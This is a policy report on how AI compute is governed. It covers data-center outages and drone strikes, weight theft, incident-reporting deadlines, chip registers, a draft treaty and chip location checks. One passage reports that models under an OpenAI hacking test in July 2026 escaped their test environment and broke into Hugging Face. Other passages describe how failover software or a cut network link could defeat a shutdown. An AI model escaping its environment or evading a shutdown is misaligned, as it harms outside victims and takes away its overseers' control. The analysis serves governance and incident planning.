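Regulators have begun to write rules for these events. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that the state will require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances and may order those that don't to disconnect. Federal regulators have told NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for data centers by the end of 2026, and requirements for staying connected are expected in 2027. Both sets of rules are meant to stop data centers from leaving the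 grid on their own. An emergency shutdown of several large sites would also need a plan for how quickly and in what order they go offline.

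## Responding to incidents: outages, attacks and misbehaving systems

Shutting down a model is the right response to only some incidents. After a fire at a data center, the operator needs to get its customers' services running again quickly, but a model that has broken into another company's computers should stay off until engineers understand why. Extra sites make it easier to restore services but harder to keep a model shut down. They help with recovery less than one would expect from their number, because separate sites can depend on the same software or be in range of the same war.

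| Incident | First sign | Containment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Errors, usually within minutes | Stop the fault from spreading to other systems | Repair the fault and restart services in order |
| Physical attack | Fire, damage or loss of power | Protect staff and the remaining sites | Move the work elsewhere and rebuild |
| Theft of weights | Possibly none | Close the security gap | The service never stopped, but the thief keeps the copy |
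| Model acting outside its instructions | Odd behavior in the logs, or a complaint from a victim | Stop or restrict every copy | Fix or replace the model before restarting it |

### The Virginia outage of October 2025

On October 19, 2025, a software fault in northern Virginia disrupted online services around the world. It began at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps failed, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*

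AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the fault, which affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach DynamoDB, other programs look up its network addresses in the domain name system, the internet's address book. One AWS program regularly writes new lists of addresses, and three copies of a second program put the latest list into effect. The copies run in separate groups of data centers so that the work can continue if one group fails.

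That night, one copy was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy installed a much newer list. The late copy overwrote this with its old one. The other copy's routine cleanup then deleted old lists, including the one now in use. This left DynamoDB without any addresses, and the automatic system couldn't repair the record. AWS ran several copies for reliability, but two of them caused the fault by interfering with each other.

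Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the whole incident lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The system that keeps track of AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them. When it tried to reconnect, there were so many that its attempts expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system. Later that morning, automatic health checks started removing working equipment from service, and engineers had to turn off the automatic removal to get the capacity back.

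Some effects reached well beyond Virginia. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region could not use one type of login to search data in Redshift, another database service, because Redshift relied on a system in Virginia to check those users. AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but a related system supplied invalid account information and locked customers out. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies throughout, although updates to and from Virginia were slow.

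An AI company could have the same weakness. If it runs a model in ten countries but checks every customer's login in one of them, a fault there can stop all ten sites. A country cap would spread out the chips but not the login system. But central control of software also has an advantage, because it let AWS switch off the faulty automation worldwide after the outage, which kept the same fault from occurring in another region while engineers fixed it.

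### Drone strikes on three sites

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the zones in a region are all within 100 km of one another. At that distance they can exchange data quickly, and a customer that spreads its work across them can usually keep running through a fire or power failure in one.

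In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain. Water from the fire suppression systems added to the damage. At first, AWS reported only that "objects" had hit a data center and caused a fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. It confirmed the drone strikes late the next day. Two of the three AWS zones in the Emirates were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services had trouble because they depended on the other two, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

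The attacks continued into early April, and *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware) reported that AWS expected repairs to take several months. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that a second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the zones in the Emirates. *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* (CircleID) notes that the company has not disclosed how many customers lost data.

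AWS said that most customers restarted in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Some did so within days. EnterpriseAM, a business news site that used AWS, moved to servers elsewhere and restored missing data by hand from its own computers. It reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and several payment firms were also back, while Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down. Having a copy of the data far away mattered most. A customer that had spread its data over every zone in Bahrain, but kept no copy elsewhere, could lose all of it.

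The strikes also show a weakness in measuring spread by the number of countries. Chips divided between the Emirates and Bahrain would count as spread out under a country cap. But both countries host American military bases, and the same war damaged data centers in both, so sites in the two countries share a risk. Dividing the chips between the Emirates and Finland would give an operator better protection against war.

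### The cost of spare capacity

Moving a large AI service is harder than moving a website, because it takes thousands of AI chips that nobody else is using. Suppose an operator has n equal sites and needs N chips to serve its customers. To keep serving all of them after losing one site, it must own

N × n / (n − 1) chips.

For an operator that needs 900,000 H100s, at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the reserve comes to this:

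| Sites | Chips the operator must own | Spare chips | Cost of the spare chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800,000 | 900,000 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 1,200,000 | 300,000 | $9 billion |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $3 billion |

Operators that want a reserve therefore have a good reason to use several sites even without a cap. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly argue that a network of data centers across allied countries is more resilient than any single point of failure. But the calculation assumes that sites fail one at a time. If the four sites are in two pairs, and a war could disable both sites in a pair, the operator needs 1,800,000 chips, as many as with two sites.

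### Stolen weights

An operator may not notice that a model's weights have been stolen, because the thief only copies them and the service keeps working. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services and insiders among the potential thieves. The best time to catch them is during the transfer, and limiting how fast data can leave the building gives the operator more time to do so.

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and each site can send out at most 100 megabits per second. Copying the weights from one site would take at least 22 hours. A thief with access to ten sites that hold the same file could copy a different tenth from each and finish in a little over two hours. Each site would also send out only a tenth as much unusual traffic, so the operator would have to compare records from all ten to see the theft clearly.

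Once a thief has copied the file, the operator can close the security gap and change passwords, but it can't get the copy back. It also has to check its other sites, since the passwords the thief used may work there too.

Brookings warns that intruders might manipulate an AI system as well as steal from it. Having several copies helps a little, because engineers can compare the files to spot an altered one. A single offline backup would serve the same purpose with less risk of theft.

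### A model that attacked another company

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes an attack in July 2026 that began as a test at OpenAI. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models hacked the systems around the test, escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

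These dates don't establish when OpenAI first noticed, but they show that a victim may have to respond to an attack without knowing where it comes from, and only the developer can stop the model itself. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth notes that it could have been much worse at a hospital or on a power grid.

A developer can end an internal test without affecting customers, but to withdraw a deployed model it has to stop or restrict every copy. If it also sells the model through other companies' clouds, each of them has to block access too. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours and took 19 days to restore one of them worldwide. Because Anthropic was acting on a government order, the case is only a partial guide to how quickly a developer would act if its own model misbehaved.

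### Keeping a service running or keeping it stopped

Operators often set up their systems so that when a site fails, software automatically moves the site's customers to another one, sometimes before they notice. A hospital would want this after a drone strike on a site. But if officials close a site because its model is dangerous, the same software may treat the closure as an ordinary failure and move the customers to another copy of the model. The operator with ten sites and 100,000 spare chips could lose a site and still offer the dangerous model to every customer.

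One remedy is a central list of withdrawn models that every site checks before starting a model. The operator must also decide what a site should do when it can't reach the list. If sites refuse to start anything, a fault like the one in Virginia could stop the operator's services everywhere. If they start models anyway, someone could defeat a shutdown by cutting a site's connection. An operator might reasonably have sites that can't reach the list refuse to start models with dangerous abilities but still start ordinary ones.

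The operator can also keep an older model ready to take over. Customers then get worse service instead of none, provided the older model doesn't have the same fault.

Introducing new versions gradually also limits the damage. Suppose an operator has ten sites, a new version gives one dangerous answer a day at each site that runs it, engineers notice after ten such answers, and withdrawing it takes another day. If all ten sites get it at once, engineers notice after one day, and customers receive 20 dangerous answers. If only one site gets it at first, customers receive 11, but engineers take ten days to notice. An operator with a single large site can do much the same by giving the new version to a tenth of its customers.

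### Reporting deadlines

State laws on AI incidents apply mainly to the company that developed the model, wherever its data centers are. In California, developers of the most advanced models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. New York's deadline will be 72 hours when its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's guide. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

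The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

| Jurisdiction | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
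| New York | Starts January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| European Union | In force, with a voluntary code | Without undue delay. Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for theft of weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

Some serious incidents fall below these thresholds. California's law covers theft of weights and loss of control mainly when they cause death or injury. The state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November, California officials recommended wider incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents this recommendation alongside a proposed power to order emergency shutdowns, but neither is law yet.

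Suppose an operator in California runs its own model in Germany for customers in New York and France. At 9 a.m. on Monday, January 11, 2027, it discovers that the model has acted outside its instructions and caused a death. Suppose also that every deadline runs from that moment. If more people are in danger, the operator must tell law enforcement in California by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Its report to New York is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, its report under the European code by January 21 and its ordinary California report by January 26. It would probably write one report by Thursday and adapt it for the others.

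If another company runs the German data center, the developer still has to make these reports. The data center company must separately follow the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires a warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. These duties would matter more after a break-in or an attack on the building. A cap that moved chips into more countries would therefore mostly add reports about data centers, while the number of reports about models would depend more on where the developer does business and where people are harmed.

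An incident report in New York must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI. A developer could supply all of this without saying where the model was running or how many copies existed, and another government would need to know both to help contain the model.

State agencies can reduce duplicate reporting by accepting an equivalent federal rule. California's law allows this, according to the text on CounselStack, and so does New York's, according to Davis Polk. Neither provision helps with reports to foreign governments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose common incident reporting standards among democracies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), another Carnegie report, predicts that many governments will want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

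A common form could include the model's version, the countries where it runs and whether the developer has stopped every copy. Governments would also need permission to share reports, since developers submit theirs to California confidentially. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the response to a loss of control to fall to whichever governments are able and willing to act, which may not be the ones that received the report.

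## Rules that could accompany or replace a cap

Besides setting exposure limits, financial regulators add up what a borrower owes to all its lenders, apply one another's rules, limit some market totals and require many trades to go through supervised clearing houses. Each has a possible counterpart for compute, which governments could adopt with or without a cap. Nobody has tried these counterparts together on AI chips, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from finance and from published proposals.

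| Financial rule | Counterpart for compute | What it could fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up a borrower's debts to all lenders | A register of chips by site, operator and user | Nobody knows one developer's or one country's total | A leak would expose customers and locations |
| Reciprocity | Host states enforce one another's stop orders | A site abroad keeps running | One government's mistake spreads |
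| A limit on all investors' combined holdings | A limit on a country's total compute | Several operators depend on the same host state | Someone has to decide who gets the room |
| Central clearing | Gathering chips in declared data centers | Scattered chips are hard to count and stop | A few sites and authorities become points of failure |

### A register of chips

Germany has kept a register of large loans since the 1930s. Lenders report borrowers who owe €1 million or more, and the central bank adds up the reports and tells each lender the borrower's total debt. Information like this would have helped Archegos's banks. For international borrowers, Pozdyshev and colleagues suggest a shared database of connected borrowers, so that banks and countries would group companies in the same way.

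A register of chips would need to record who uses them as well as who runs them. In this hypothetical one, developer X rents from three operators:

| Site | Host state | Operator | User | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | North | X | 60,000 |
| 2 | A | South | X | 60,000 |
| 3 | A | East | Y | 60,000 |
| 4 | B | West | X | 60,000 |

No operator has more than 60,000 chips, but country A hosts 180,000, and X uses 180,000 across two countries. Without the column for users, an authority would miss X's total and might not know that stopping X's model would require sending orders to three companies.

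The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a register in which countries would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and how the chips are connected. They would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified their destruction, which would make it harder to report working chips as scrap. Countries would not have to list who uses the chips, so an authority would have to get that information from the operators.

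Ansari rates a chip registry as "near-term," meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Registration could start at the few factories that make advanced chips. Chips already smuggled are harder to register because their owners won't report them. Analysts can look for suspicious trade routes in customs data, but finding a route doesn't locate every chip shipped along it.

The register would also be valuable to spies and military planners, since it would list every large site. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing national totals widely and limiting addresses and customer names to a smaller group, though that group would have to be trustworthy.

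### Enforcing another country's order

Under reciprocity, bank regulators apply one another's rules to their own banks. In a similar agreement for compute, a host state would agree to close a data center, or stop a particular model there, when another member issued a valid order. Courts already do something similar for private disputes under the New York Convention, which more than 170 countries have joined. They enforce arbitration awards made in other countries and can refuse only on limited grounds.

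The benefit could be large when a model runs in many places. If 20 host states decided independently and an agreement raised each one's chance of complying from 95 to 99 percent, the chance that all of them complied would rise from 36 to 82 percent.

But mistakes would spread too. In the earlier example, four host states each had a 5 percent chance per year of wrongly closing a site. Without reciprocity, a mistake closes one site and the other three keep serving customers. With reciprocity, a mistake by any one state closes all four, so the chance of losing every site by mistake is 19 percent per year.

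As a compromise, the host state could enforce foreign orders immediately but only for a few days, while it reviewed the evidence. This would work better for a dangerous model than for a hospital service with no substitute, so the agreement would also need to list the services that operators could keep running on an older model. The coalition of democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose would be a good place to start, because its members would already share standards for reporting incidents. The coalition would not cover China, or a host state that stayed out to attract data centers.

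### Limiting a country's total

India limits the share of its government bonds that foreign investors together may hold. A similar limit on compute would apply to the combined total of all companies' chips in a country.

The five operators in the earlier example could put 350,000 chips in one country without breaking a 7 percent limit, but a national limit of 200,000 would leave out 150,000. The government that set the limit would have to decide whose chips to exclude. If it allocated space first come, first served, companies would rush to reserve space they might not need. If it gave each operator 40,000, some might not have enough for an efficient site. India has at times auctioned the remaining room under its bond limits, but an auction of chip permits would favor the richest operators, so a limit meant to reduce dependence on one country could increase dependence on a few companies.

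A fixed limit would also need regular revision. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold in a year, a limit that started at 5 percent of the world total would be 2 percent of it a year later. Setting the limit as a percentage of world compute would avoid this, but would require a reliable estimate of the total, which is another reason to have a register.

A host state has little reason to impose a limit meant to reduce its own bargaining power. Chip-exporting countries would probably have to enforce it, but they could not easily count chips from a supplier outside the agreement.

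### What a clearing house does

Before 2008, banks traded most derivatives directly with one another. When a large bank was in trouble, the others often couldn't tell who would lose money if it failed. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed that standardized derivatives should go through central clearing houses by the end of 2012.

When two banks agree on a trade, the clearing house replaces their contract with two new ones, one with each bank, so that neither bank depends on the other. This also cancels offsetting debts. If bank A owes B €100 million, B owes C the same amount and C owes A the same amount, the clearing house spares them from making three payments because each bank's debt cancels its claim.

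The clearing house now bears the loss if a bank fails, so every day it collects cash from members whose contracts have lost value and pays it to those whose contracts have gained. Members also post a deposit, called initial margin, and contribute to a shared default fund. If a member fails, the clearing house typically hedges the member's contracts and auctions them to the others. The failed member's margin and fund contribution cover any loss first, then usually some of the clearing house's own money, and then the other members' contributions.

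This worked well when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008. LCH.Clearnet, a London clearing house, had to deal with 66,390 of Lehman's interest rate swaps, in which two parties exchange fixed and variable interest payments. The swaps had a face value of $9 trillion, though the amount at risk was far smaller. Traders from other member banks helped LCH.Clearnet hedge the swaps, and it auctioned them within about three weeks. It used roughly a third of Lehman's margin, and no other member lost money. Many of the derivatives that Lehman had traded outside clearing houses took years to settle.

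Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm fared worse in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts with his own money, had bet that the gap between Nordic and German power prices would narrow. The gap widened in one day by about 17 times its usual daily change, and he couldn't pay what he owed. After using up his margin, Nasdaq Clearing still had a loss of €114 million. It covered €7 million itself and took the other €107 million from its members' default fund, about two thirds of the money in it, so companies that had never traded with Aas paid for most of the loss. Sweden's financial regulator later fined the clearing house 300 million kronor for weaknesses in its risk management.

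The two cases differ partly because interest rate swaps had many potential buyers, while few firms wanted a huge position in Nordic electricity. Nasdaq Clearing survived, but the loss illustrates critics' concern that a clearing house is a single point of failure. Clearing houses failed in Paris in 1974 and Kuala Lumpur in 1983, and Hong Kong's needed a rescue after the 1987 stock market crash. Today the largest banks belong to several clearing houses, so one bank's failure could strain them all at once.

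### Gathering chips in declared data centers

The closest counterpart to a clearing house for compute is to move chips into declared data centers, which are registered with an authority and open to its inspectors. Like a clearing house, this system would let a supervisor see activity and would set a procedure for failures in advance. But a clearing house can also cancel opposite trades and cover losses from a fund, whereas one dangerous training run can't offset another and compensation can't undo a theft of weights.

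The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, is the most detailed plan of this kind. Its main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical AI |
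| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared data centers |
| Moving and registering those clusters | Within 120 days |

The ban's threshold is one hundredth of the AI Diffusion rule's threshold for restricting training abroad, and the researchers acknowledge that training some existing models took more computation than the ban would allow. They present all these figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

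The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training, because someone with a small undeclared cluster could not easily train beyond the limit. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. However, the training needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, the 16 chips could reach the same ability as the two-year run in 27 days. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips, which is probably its most controversial provision.

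Large data centers could stay where they are and remain in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues think authorities could find the largest sites in days or weeks, but expect moving the chips to take longer if the receiving sites need more space. In that case, the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, since building a data center in the United States takes about two years. A staged version would cover clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30.

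A technical body could order a pause in a training run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behavior, and operators would have to turn off chips whose use the body could not verify. The United States and China would at first be the only members of a council above this body, and each could veto the body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve any monitored training run in writing before it began. Either country could therefore prevent a run from starting or overrule an order to pause one, even on its own territory.

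Surprise inspections have the same weakness. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council had approved a visit, but approval would need the consent of both members, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to partly make up for this. If a country kept breaking the treaty, others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on its chips.

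The plan is also weaker against finished models than against new ones. It is based on an August 2025 judgment that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. If that is no longer true, the treaty would also have to restrict inference, which is much harder to check.

### Objections to central control

Concentrating chips makes them easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because a country is less likely to cheat if others can disable its sites. But an enemy could also exploit this in a war, as Iran did against Amazon's data centers. Governments could limit the damage by spreading chips across a moderate number of sites. In the earlier example of an operator with a million chips, inspecting 10 sites took five inspectors and inspecting 100 took nine. With 100 sites, an attack on one would destroy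 1 percent of the chips instead of 10 percent, although the operator might have to protect ten times as many copies of its models.

Gathering chips could also increase the bargaining power of host states. Foreign inspectors can report that a government has seized a data center, but they can't prevent the seizure. Chips that needed regular authorization from outside the country would be less useful to a government that seized them. Ansari describes one design in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. Such a system would shift power to whoever issued the licenses, which Ansari expects many countries to find unacceptable.

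The most serious objection is that a government could abuse a central off-switch and the monitoring behind it. It might close a rival's AI company, cut off an opposition group or demand favors in return for approval. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some of these risks, but they argue that the present course is worse because superintelligence could give overwhelming power to one to ten people. They also suggest safeguards such as shared control, narrow legal powers and public reporting.

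That reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon more than those who don't. Two of its supporters, Barnett and Scher, made a less favorable comparison in their earlier research agenda. They rated the danger of a lasting bad regime as medium if countries built an off-switch and halted AI development, the same as under light regulation like today's, and as high if the US government ran a project to win the AI race. But they think light regulation is unlikely to last, so the choice may be between a halt with medium danger and a US project with high danger.

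Sharing authority over the off-switch among several governments would make abuse harder, but how much harder depends on the voting rule. As a hypothetical example, suppose each government, independently of the others, has a 90 percent chance of supporting a necessary stop and a 10 percent chance per year of wanting an unjustified one.

| Who has to agree to a stop | A necessary stop happens | An unjustified stop in a year |
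|---|---|---|
| One government with sole control | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two governments | 81% | 1% |
| Any one of five | Over 99.9% | 41% |
| Any three of five | 99% | 0.9% |
| All five | 59% | Under 0.1% |

Majority control does much better than sole control on both measures. The advantage would shrink if three of the five were close allies who usually voted together. The results would also change if chips needed continuing permission from all five governments to run. Any one government could then stop the chips by refusing to renew its permission, so the third row of the table would apply instead of the last.

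Ansari classifies hardware that would require several governments to approve a training run as speculative. No prototype exists yet, and there is no settled answer to what should happen when one of the governments doesn't respond. Until engineers build the hardware, shared authority would depend on treaties, inspectors and the cooperation of operators.

### Chip location checks in 2026

Checking a chip's location is easier than controlling it remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes to come back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes a millisecond or less, the chip can be no more than 150 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security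 features that could support the check.

For example, a chip in southern China would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away. The check could therefore show that a chip was in Southeast Asia and not in China. But a reply within a millisecond could come from either Singapore or Johor, so a country cap that treated the two differently would need more precise measurements or inspections. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy.

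The check locates whatever holds the chip's secret key. If someone extracted the key and put it in another device, that device could answer from the approved site while the chip ran elsewhere. The check also can't identify the chip's user. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, the chips would pass because they would be where the seller had declared them. Only a rule on remote access would apply to that arrangement.

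| Method | What it could show or do | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of trade data | Suspicious shipping routes | Usable now |
| Location check by software | That a chip is near a trusted server | Near-term |
| Chip registry | A chip's recorded history from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| Counter built into the chip | How much computing the chip has done | Needs research and development |
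| Off-switch built into the chip | Stops the chip if its authorization lapses | Needs research and development |

The US Congress has been considering a requirement to check chips' locations since May 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would allow inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

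Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. The company would not say whether this could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Because the tool reports to the customer, it would be of little use against customers who smuggle chips themselves.

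The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. If a company can predict an audit, it can arrange for the right chips to be there that day. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, also objects that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The concern about audits is valid regardless of the deadline, but random or short-notice visits would largely address it.

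Pressure on Congress grew in early December, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted after 11 hours of questioning that some of the company's chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He said Nvidia hadn't known. Senators then pressed him on how many chips were involved, one of the questions that prompted McGuire (2026), *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule on remote access as the first policy response to the affair. Nvidia now plans to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, according to *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (Radar Digital, 2026).

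On December 3 a Senate committee chairman gave the last approval leaders needed to attach three chip export bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November the Chip Security Act had been one of three candidates for attachment. The main bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200 (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not passed the package by December 5.

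Even a strong law would take time to cover most chips. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters and similar hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Those last four years may be an overestimate if compute keeps growing as fast as it has since 2024. At that rate, two years after all new chips began to include the hardware, older chips would supply only about 16 percent of all compute. But those older chips would still include every chip that exists today, and Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share. They think engineers could add security to older chips within one or two years if someone already knew where the chips were.
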